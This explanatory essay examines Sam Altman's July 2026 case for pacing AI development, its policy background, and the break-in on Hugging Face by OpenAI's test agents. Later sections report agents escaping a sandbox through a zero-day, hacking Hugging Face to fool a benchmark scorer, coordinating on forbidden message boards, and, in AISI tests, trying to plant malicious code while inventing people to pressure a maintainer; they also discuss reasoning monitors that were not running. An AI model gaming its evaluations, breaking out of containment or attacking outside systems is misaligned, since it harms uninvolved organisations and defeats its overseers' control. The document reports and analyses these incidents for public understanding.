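# Sam Altman's July 2026 case for pacing AI so that computer systems and society can prepare

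## Background: Altman, OpenAI and AI in mid-2026

In late July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to prepare for stronger systems. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop or release more capable AI, while a pause temporarily halts a stated activity, such as training a model, altogether. Altman made the remark days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, while being tested. He seemed an unlikely person to make it, as Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called him "a leading proponent of AI acceleration".

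Altman co-founded OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told a Senate committee that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. He conceded that the term is weakly defined, but he roughly means a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. OpenAI's closest American rivals are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google.

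These companies compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models existing at a given time. By 2026 the models increasingly worked as agents, meaning that they carried out multi-step tasks by themselves, using computers and other tools. The change was quick. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, the best Claude model of March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later the figure was twelve hours. (The underlying measure counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds about half the time, so a twelve-hour agent still fails a lot.)

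Several computer security terms come up often in this argument. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it don't know about, so no fix exists when someone uses it. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, but it protects a computer only once it is installed there. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a developer tests a model, meant to keep anything the model does from reaching the outside world.

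### What Altman had said about slowing down

The first big public fight over slowing AI came in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on training AI more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The signatories said governments should impose the moratorium if developers could not quickly arrange it themselves.

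Altman did not sign the letter. At an MIT event in April, he complained that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. But Business Insider quoted him agreeing with "parts of the thrust", and he pointed out that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months between training and releasing it. He disagreed with the signatories over timing, as they wanted a delay before training began and OpenAI had put its own between training and release.

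A month later Altman went considerably further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They considered how the leading developers might coordinate on AI far more capable than people. One option amounted to pacing. Developers would jointly agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to limit growth in frontier capability "to a certain rate per year", both to keep development safe and to help society absorb the new systems. They gave no rate and no way of measuring one. They also argued against trying to stop superintelligence, because the benefits were too attractive, the cost of building it was falling each year and the number of builders was rising. Stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

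Within about two months in 2023, Altman had criticised an open letter calling for a halt and suggested a limit on the speed of AI development. By the end of May he had also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised.

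He moved the other way on government approval of models. In 2023 he told senators that a new agency to license the technology was his "number one" recommendation for making AI safe. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, he warned that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* instead applies the word to proposals that developers vet their systems before release, but on either account he had dropped his call for a licensing agency.

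Two months after that hearing, the comedian Theo Von asked Altman on a podcast whether AI development should slow down. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) paraphrases his answer: if OpenAI does not move quickly, someone else will, and AI could slip away from the people most mindful of its social consequences. A commentary on LessWrong, *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, quotes him saying that well-meaning people "get blinded by competition" and caught up in incentives that are bad for society, and adding "I include us in this". The commentary complains that he said nothing about humans losing control of AI, even when Von asked what frightened him.

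The race argument applies only to slowing down alone, and OpenAI had left open the possibility of everyone slowing together. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), the company wrote that safety research could inform decisions such as "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI approached recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor. The company also called for a resilience effort modelled on the cybersecurity field. Altman's July 2026 remark therefore had a longer history than the accelerationist label suggests, although until then slowing down had been a question for later.

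### Mythos, the executive order and two visits to Congress

A rival's announcement brought that date closer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, reported that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had in a few weeks found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, across every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

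The totals came from Anthropic, but there was some evidence to support them. Maintainers had already patched those three examples. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which hide the details but let anyone check later that the company knew them in April.

Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Under this approach, called staged access, chosen defenders get a new model before the public does. Anthropic's reason for urgency was close to the one Altman would give in July. It wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while frontier models were likely to advance substantially within months. In April, Anthropic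 concluded from this that defenders had to start at once, but not that developers should slow down.

The disclosure pushed the Trump administration, which had favoured leaving AI companies alone, into supervising releases. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its policy statement commits the government to working with companies to modernise information systems and "harden them against external threats". Altman used the same verb, "harden", eight weeks later. Several provisions directly concern defence, including one for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

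The part of the executive order that mattered most to OpenAI gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and an access framework for AI models. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, calculated that the deadline was August 1. The agencies had to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would determine which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The framework would be voluntary and would let a developer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

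Those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, who get it ahead of the public, so the total wait could be longer. The period was a compromise. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft that the administration rejected had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would not publish it, which makes it hard to judge from outside how the framework turned out.

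Altman was in Washington the day after the signing, with meetings planned at the White House and with House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Bernie Sanders. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his message, citing people familiar with it. Altman's position was that Congress should reject any requirement that developers win federal approval before a launch, and should instead put more money into AI testing at the Commerce Department and hire scientists who know cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

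OpenAI's written plan called for mandatory evaluations of advanced models, according to Ground News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, whereas Trump's order had left them voluntary. But the evaluating body could only assess a model and recommend changes, not block its release, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint* explains. If testers found a model too dangerous for the world's existing defences, the developer would still decide whether to wait, while competing in the race Altman had described to Von. The plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. By the standard OpenAI had set the previous November, this meant the question of slowing the whole field was getting nearer, some weeks before the first break-in by OpenAI's agents.

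On June 4, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development while social institutions and safety research caught up. It reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's own codebase. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. If one company stopped alone, it wrote, the main effect would be that a different company would lead. Verification is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Nor had anyone settled what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

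"I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of the proposal in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. His suspicion is reasonable, because a promise that takes effect only once a verification system exists requires little of a company until somebody builds one. Anthropic did commit to researching what such a system would need.

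### Release restrictions in June and July

While the agencies worked on the framework, the government improvised with export controls. On June 12 the Commerce Department used them to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone. The department withdrew the controls about three weeks later, after evaluating the risk that the models would reach people who would misuse them.

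On June 25, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and started a preview for around 20 companies the next day, but said this was not how it preferred to release models.

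The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. By July 8 the administration had lifted its restrictions, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and on July 9 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly. Altman said that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials. He did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

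That was a modest form of pacing, which delayed the release by about two weeks. It shows that a government request could hold back a frontier model without a licensing law. As long as the changes stay private, it is impossible to say how much safer the delay made anyone.

Altman's next trip to Washington grew out of the same unfinished process. On July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the company's head of global public affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week on a new family of models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026). Lehane expected the review framework within weeks. Officials were also considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was in Washington to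 promote a similar idea. Days earlier, the Chinese startup Moonshot had added new pressure by releasing Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Lehane said Kimi K3 showed that the United States needed a process for getting its leading models to cybersecurity specialists.

Constantin (2026), in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*, described the planned pitch on July 26. Altman would present a model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, along with teams of agents that coordinate their work. He would also have to account for the model's record of repeatedly getting around its own safeguards. He wanted speedy approval from the administration.

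## What Altman said in the last days of July

Altman had publicly raised the prospect of slowing down before he met lawmakers that week. Patrick O'Shaughnessy's investing podcast, *Invest Like the Best*, released an interview with him on Tuesday, July 28, and the next day he took questions from reporters on Capitol Hill. His July case for pacing rests mostly on one sentence from each occasion. Both were spoken answers, so it would be unfair to read them too strictly, but the wording matters because there is so little of it.

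### The podcast

Safety took up a small part of the interview. The episode notes from Invest Like the Best also list OpenAI's new Jalapeno chip, robotics, the origins of ChatGPT and raising children who will never know a world without abundant intelligence. The discussion of the Hugging Face break-in starts at 14:39 and lasts a little over three minutes. The podcast's sponsors sell expense management, compliance audits and software for investment managers, so Altman was probably telling people with money to invest that AI development might have to go slower.

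Park (2026), in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*, quotes Altman calling the break-in "extremely sci-fi" and saying it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". He concluded, in words Axios also quotes, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He wanted society to have enough time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

News coverage softened this. Ground News' *Sam Altman is ready to decelerate* collected several reports, including one in which society gets "a chance to catch up" and another in which it gets "time to prepare". The site's own summary used the word "adapt".

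"Harden" is narrower than any of these. In computer security, hardening a system means fixing its flaws, adding defences and preparing to recover from an attack. A hospital that patches its servers and keeps offline copies of its records is hardening, whereas a school that rewrites its exams because pupils have chatbots is adapting to AI. The word implies an attacker, so it suits a conversation about a break-in but leaves out much of what people usually worry about with AI and society, such as lost jobs.

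Still, Altman said that society would harden, and he didn't mention computers in that sentence. A natural reading is that he meant the computing ecosystem, the software, hardware, networks and maintainers that computer users jointly depend on. But he may have meant something wider, since in June he had asked Congress to hire experts on biological weapons as well as cybersecurity.

Altman had already suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability in 2023, so the NDTV report on Ground News' list wasn't quite right to say he was calling for pacing "in a first". His earlier suggestion was about a superintelligence that nobody had built, while this time he was reacting to models that OpenAI had running in its own tests.

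### On Capitol Hill

On July 29 Altman met lawmakers behind closed doors and discussed OpenAI's new models, the break-in and regulation, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). The deadline for the administration's testing framework was a few days away. Kanchwala, in *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*, cites a CNBC report that Altman had already seen the proposed framework and was due to meet the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, that week.

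A reporter asked Altman whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems. "I mean there could be, yeah," he replied. Asked whether the company was looking into those systems, he said "Thank you" and moved on. That was an awkward answer from someone who wanted to give defenders time, because the owner of a compromised system can't repair it until someone finds and reports the problem.

Altman was also asked whether he planned to discuss slowing AI development with the Trump administration. "I wouldn't use the word deceleration," he said. But he confirmed that "we've talked about the need to pace it as the models get more capable", and said he thought this was "in everyone's interest".

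Journalists read that answer in opposite ways. Axios reported that he had discussed a need to slow AI development with White House officials, while Kanchwala wrote that he emphasised pacing development "rather than slowing it". The Axios reading is closer to the substance, because a limit gives people extra time only if it makes development slower than it would otherwise have been.

Altman's distinction holds only if AI progress is speeding up and developers keep it at its present speed. Progress would then be slower than it would otherwise have been, but no slower than today. This would help only if defenders can keep up with that speed, and his reaction to the break-in suggests that he doubted they could.

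He also had more ordinary reasons to avoid the word. One headline about the podcast had just called him "ready to decelerate", and AI enthusiasts use "decel" as an insult. He needed the administration's goodwill too. President Trump told reporters the same day that "we're looking at controls", but said he did not want restrictions that would leave the United States "second to China".

Altman said on a podcast on Tuesday that developers "may" have to pace AI, and on Capitol Hill on Wednesday he spoke of a "need" to do so, at least as models became more capable. The change in wording could reflect a firmer position or just loose speech, so it is weak evidence that his view changed.

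Altman shared this vocabulary with Pacing the Frontier, a July 28 statement by AI company staff that asked the US government to help build tools for pacing. He told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* quotes its line that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". That is even more cautious than Altman's sentence, because someone can want the option of slowing down and still hope never to use it.

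He also told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. This reveals little about what he wanted the law to require, because even OpenAI's June plan, which left the decision on release to the developer, would count as federal legislation.

### The argument, step by step

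Altman never set out his reasoning formally. Pieced together from the two days, it goes roughly like this:

1. The newest AI models have jumped to levels of capability that society is not ready for.
2. The Hugging Face break-in showed that this jump had happened.
3. If this is the new rate of progress, defences will fall further and further behind.
4. Slower development would give society time to harden.
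5. Therefore, developers may have to pace AI development.

Most of this is close to what Altman said, apart from the claim that defences will keep falling behind. He seems to have assumed that, and the argument depends on it. A break-in can show that AI models have gained a capability, but not how soon they will gain the next one.

The day before the podcast appeared, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman thought AI had reached the singularity, a supposed point at which technological progress feeds on itself and outruns people's ability to follow it. An expert in the article objects that the Hugging Face break-in doesn't prove this. The objection seems right insofar as one event is poor evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

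How much AI developers need to slow down depends on whether the problem is a single jump in capability or a sustained rate of progress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI reaches a new capability level every six months, and that society needs a year to harden against each level and can only deal with one at a time. Society would then fall one more level behind every year. A single six-month delay would leave the backlog one level smaller than it would otherwise have been, but it would then grow as fast as before. To stop it growing, developers would have to halve their speed for as long as hardening took a year. If there were instead one big jump followed by slower progress, a single delay might be enough.

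In one sentence on the podcast, Altman spoke of pacing a "rate", which sounds like a lasting limit, but he also wanted society to harden around "some of these new capability levels", which sounds like a job that could be finished.

In the same invented example, nobody would have to slow down if defenders learned to harden against each level in six months. Altman's case therefore also depends on defences being unable to speed up enough by themselves, and on defenders using the extra time well.

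By late July Anthropic was also talking about pacing, but for a different reason. NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development* reported that the company believed its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to a need for tools that could deliberately pace frontier development. If the break-in turned out to be due more to a badly built sandbox than to a leap in capability, Altman would lose much of his evidence, but Anthropic's case would be largely unaffected.

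His conclusion is easier to defend than the premises, mainly because it is so weak. It would be reasonable to say "we may have to" even if there were only a one in five chance that pacing would prove necessary. The conclusion is enough to justify preparing for a slowdown, for example by working out how to measure one, but not enough to justify starting one.

### What he left open

Altman did not specify who would slow down. On the podcast, "we" could have meant OpenAI, the leading developers or humanity. One report listed by Ground News described developers slowing "voluntarily". The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, however, describes an earlier post in which Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company wanted an international body that could slow AI development. OpenAI could start a voluntary slowdown immediately,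 whereas an international body would need governments to agree on its powers and might take years.

It is also unclear what he wanted to slow. "AI development" could cover training new models, using them for research inside the company, or releasing them to customers, and these activities create different dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a company that delayed only its public releases could still have had the same accident. But delaying a release protects people from criminals who would misuse the model.

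In September Altman became somewhat more specific. Axios (2026) interviewed him early that month and reported that he expected companies like his to slow releases so that their controls could catch up with their models. This differs somewhat from his July argument, because a lab's controls restrain its own models and could improve a great deal without making hospitals or power companies harder to attack. About two weeks later, Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported that Altman had written that pacing is not stopping and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, which at least established that OpenAI might go first.

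Altman gave no length of time in his July statements either. He wanted "enough" time but did not propose a test for when society had hardened sufficiently. Without one, a developer under commercial pressure could declare the job finished after a month, or a nervous regulator could keep the limit in place indefinitely, and either could say they were following his advice.

### His worry about who benefits

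Altman distrusts some of the people who make arguments like his. In the podcast, as Park quotes it, he called much of the talk about AI safety "well-founded" but said that much of it comes from people who, "even if it's slightly subconscious, want to concentrate power". He was "terrified" that people would use genuine fears about AI's dangers to justify reserving it for a "small group" whose decisions everyone else would have to trust.

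(These quotations deserve a little caution. Forkast, the site that published the article, bills Park as one of its "minds", which suggests that an AI wrote it. Its quotation about pacing does match the one in Axios word for word.)

Part of this worry is what economists call regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. If the government required an expensive licence for every frontier model, for example, OpenAI could afford one and a new competitor might not. That helps to explain why Altman spent June arguing against federal approval of models, although this position is hard to reconcile with his 2023 campaign for a licensing agency. If competitors instead agree among themselves to hold back a product, it can look a lot like collusion, even if their reasons are good.

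Altman's fear of concentrated power is also a reason to slow training, not just releases. If the labs keep training stronger models at full speed and delay only the releases, a small group has the best AI while everyone else waits because it is too dangerous. That is very close to the situation he said terrified him. The preview of GPT-5.6 for around 20 companies was a short and fairly harmless example. Slowing training avoids much of this problem because nobody has the stronger model yet. His July wording about development therefore fits his fear better than the slower releases he talked about in September.

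### A gigawatt every week

In the same interview Altman discussed a plan to build a gigawatt of new computing capacity every week. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so a year at that rate would require about 52 reactors' worth of power. Invest Like the Best summarises his earlier decisions as buying computing power "at a scale nobody thought was rational".

He thought even this had been too little. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) summarised a different interview two days before, in which Altman said OpenAI had "badly undershot" because he "got psyched out by the financial markets". Because of the shortage, the company had dropped Sora, its video generator, to free up computing power for coding.

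Buying computers and pacing AI can go together, even though they seem contradictory. Companies use the same kind of hardware to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, so a firm that cancels products for lack of computing power could easily use any capacity freed by slower training. Defenders could use some of it to look for flaws. Some people did say at the time that Altman was contradicting himself. A critic named Vizner, in an article summarized on Ground News, contrasted his triumphant tone with the break-in and with OpenAI's need to justify an enormous valuation.

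The financial incentives are harder to reconcile with slowing down. OpenAI would have to pay for all that capacity whether or not it slowed down, and investors listening would want to know where the revenue was coming from. One chapter of the episode, a few minutes after the discussion of the break-in, is titled "All the Returns Are at the Frontier". If that is right, a company that slows down while its rivals carry on has to pay for its data centres with revenue from models that earn much less.

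## The Hugging Face break-in as his reason

In the second week of July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Altman took this as a sign that models had become too capable for the world's defences. It could also mean that OpenAI had been careless with its tests. Most of the facts that help decide between these explanations came out only after he spoke.

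### What was public by July 28

Hugging Face was the first to report the intrusion, on July 16, and did not know who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but staff found no sign of tampering with the public models that other developers download. They closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement.

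Hugging Face also used AI in its defense. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), and finished within hours an analysis that would normally have taken days.

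On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse dangerous requests in order to measure the most they could do. It was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark for whether a model can turn a reported vulnerability into a working attack (Willison, 2026). According to OpenAI, the agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke in to get them. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its servers and begun containing the damage when OpenAI contacted it.

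OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated". Agents inside it could reach only an internal service for installing software, and they found a zero-day vulnerability in that service. On July 28, the day Altman's podcast interview came out, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to sell. The agents also got into four accounts on other online services, using exposed login details. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

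This was a weak basis for an argument. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asking OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. Listeners to the podcast could know that OpenAI's models had found new flaws at two technology companies, and that the victim had caught the models. Altman presumably knew more, but listeners could not tell whether anyone at OpenAI had been watching the test.

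Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, was among the first to express doubts publicly. Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed him for the July 27 article on Altman and the singularity. Jackson accepted that the models had crossed a boundary, but said that they were trying to finish a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. He said an AI that set its own goals and sustained itself would be different, and that this "didn't happen at all". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, took a similar view of the agent's intentions. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously as it mapped out what it could do.

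Jackson was disputing the claim about the singularity, and his objection weakens the case for pacing much less. An agent can be dangerous without having goals of its own. If it will break into someone else's servers to pass a test, the owner of those servers has a security problem whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

### What came out in August

On August 5 OpenAI staff gave a talk about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. They revealed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

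METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26. Two of its staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. The investigation found about 1,200 agents on the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

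METR also concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were after the benchmark's answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of its target programs. The agents had already found a shortcut to the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include.

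Some agents ruined their chances of succeeding at their own tasks by running risky experiments to help the group. That is somewhat closer to AI choosing its own goals than Jackson had acknowledged in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew about this behaviour. But the group was still trying to pass tests that people had set. Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway.

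OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered, agreed on the seven questions with METR in advance, and could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Three people could not read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The basic counts are probably about right, because METR had nearly all the messages and could trace them to particular agents. The accounts of what individual agents did are less certain.

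The biggest gap, for anyone trying to judge Altman's argument, is that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the scope. Most of the evidence on that comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was published on the same day as METR's findings, and it is fairly damaging to the company:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access.
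- On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the software installation service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board.
- By July 8 agents were back on the internet.
- On July 11 they got into Hugging Face's servers. METR's evidence indicates that Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.
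- On July 19 an alert at OpenAI picked up suspicious activity in the company's own network. The next day staff connected it with Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore learned of the attack about six days after Hugging Face had ended it, and three days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly. A company has little reason to invent a story like that about itself, so these admissions deserve more trust than OpenAI's claims about how well the repairs have worked.

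### The models or the sandbox?

The break-in supports pacing most directly if it shows that AI capability has outrun the world's defences, and there is decent evidence that it has. The agents found previously unknown flaws at two companies with competent security staff, and OpenAI reported that they did so without seeing the source code of the systems they attacked. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open-weight ones, would soon be as capable. If so, the owners of ordinary computer systems will face the same kind of attack from people who intend harm, and more time would help them prepare.

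On the other reading, OpenAI was mainly at fault, and the first remedy is for it to run its tests properly. The company had not given these agents the protections it uses for its public products. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags bad behaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimated afterwards that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On the same benchmark, giving a model the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

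Those two figures should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. For its review of the incident, it had also tuned its monitoring with hindsight to catch this kind of behaviour, so the monitoring should do very well on this case. Even so, a tool that OpenAI already had would very likely have cut the incident short, and using it didn't require slowing AI development across the industry.

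In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before OpenAI announced its next model, Astra, the interviewer challenged Brockman over the charge of carelessness. He was told that OpenAI had been talking about its models' cyber abilities since February, yet had never used them to test whether its own sandbox was secure. Brockman replied that there had been a sandbox and that the AI had done "very creative things" to get out. He conceded that defenders had lost time, partly because the industry's instinct was to restrict access to such models. But he argued that starting a couple of months sooner would have achieved much less, because the models were weaker then.

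That last point is only partly convincing. A stronger model does find more flaws, but nobody needs a frontier model to question why a supposedly isolated test shares a service that can reach the internet. Agents had already got online through that service in May. Brockman also said that early in the year some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a new sandbox from scratch, designed to be as secure as they could make it on cloud infrastructure. He didn't say whether the ExploitGym agents were in it, so either the new sandbox failed or OpenAI had a safer option and didn't use it.

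The two readings are less opposed than they look. OpenAI's poor practice largely explains why its agents were free to attack anyone, while the models' capability explains why the attack worked. Altman's argument about hardening society depends mostly on that capability, since a criminal who runs a similar model will not install OpenAI's monitoring. By switching off the safeguards, OpenAI unintentionally created something close to a criminal's version of its own model, which then attacked a real company.

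The break-in has weaknesses, though, as a demonstration of what criminals could do. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, and the ones that drove the attack used an enormous amount of computing power, which few criminal groups could afford in 2026. Hugging Face also detected the intruders and threw them out after they had taken only a limited amount of private data, and an open-weight model was good enough to help it investigate.

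Hugging Face may have been lucky. METR found that a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator of the attack it had identified, stopped running around the start of July 12, and nobody could tell METR why. The attack had lost much of its force before Hugging Face locked the agents out the next day. Hugging Face also has its own AI engineers and computing power, which hospitals and town councils usually lack.

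So the event gives Altman reasonable support for the claim that many organisations are unprepared. It is weaker support for slowing AI development, because the target did in fact cope and because part of the trouble had a cheap remedy. (Better practice was not free, either. OpenAI said that its new controls came at a cost to the speed of research, and it paused some training while it put them in place.)

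### Whether it was a one-off

OpenAI's negligence does not seem to be the whole explanation, because at least one more careful tester had similar trouble. On July 28 the security team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

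In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier in place.

AISI stressed that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos agent. Some later agents picked up accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind, so the ten runs with such actions weren't independent. Nine of them were among the 43 runs with Mythos, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in 44 runs. These few linked cases can't establish that the most capable models misbehave most.

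No agent escaped either. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which was common practice in such tests. Much else resembled the OpenAI case. Some agents had tasks that looked impossible to solve within the rules because of an error in the instructions. Nobody was monitoring the runs live for this kind of behaviour. However, AISI responded much faster and shut everything down within about an hour of the alert.

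AISI's explanation supports Altman's case better than anything in OpenAI's own account. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." This was a failure of practice, but the speed of AI progress helped cause it. If an institute that exists to test frontier models could fall behind, a school or a power company is unlikely to keep up. AISI's remedies were again fairly modest, mainly tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved.

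The Decoder noted cases beyond those AISI and OpenAI reported. It said that, according to METR, Anthropic had seen agents escape sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

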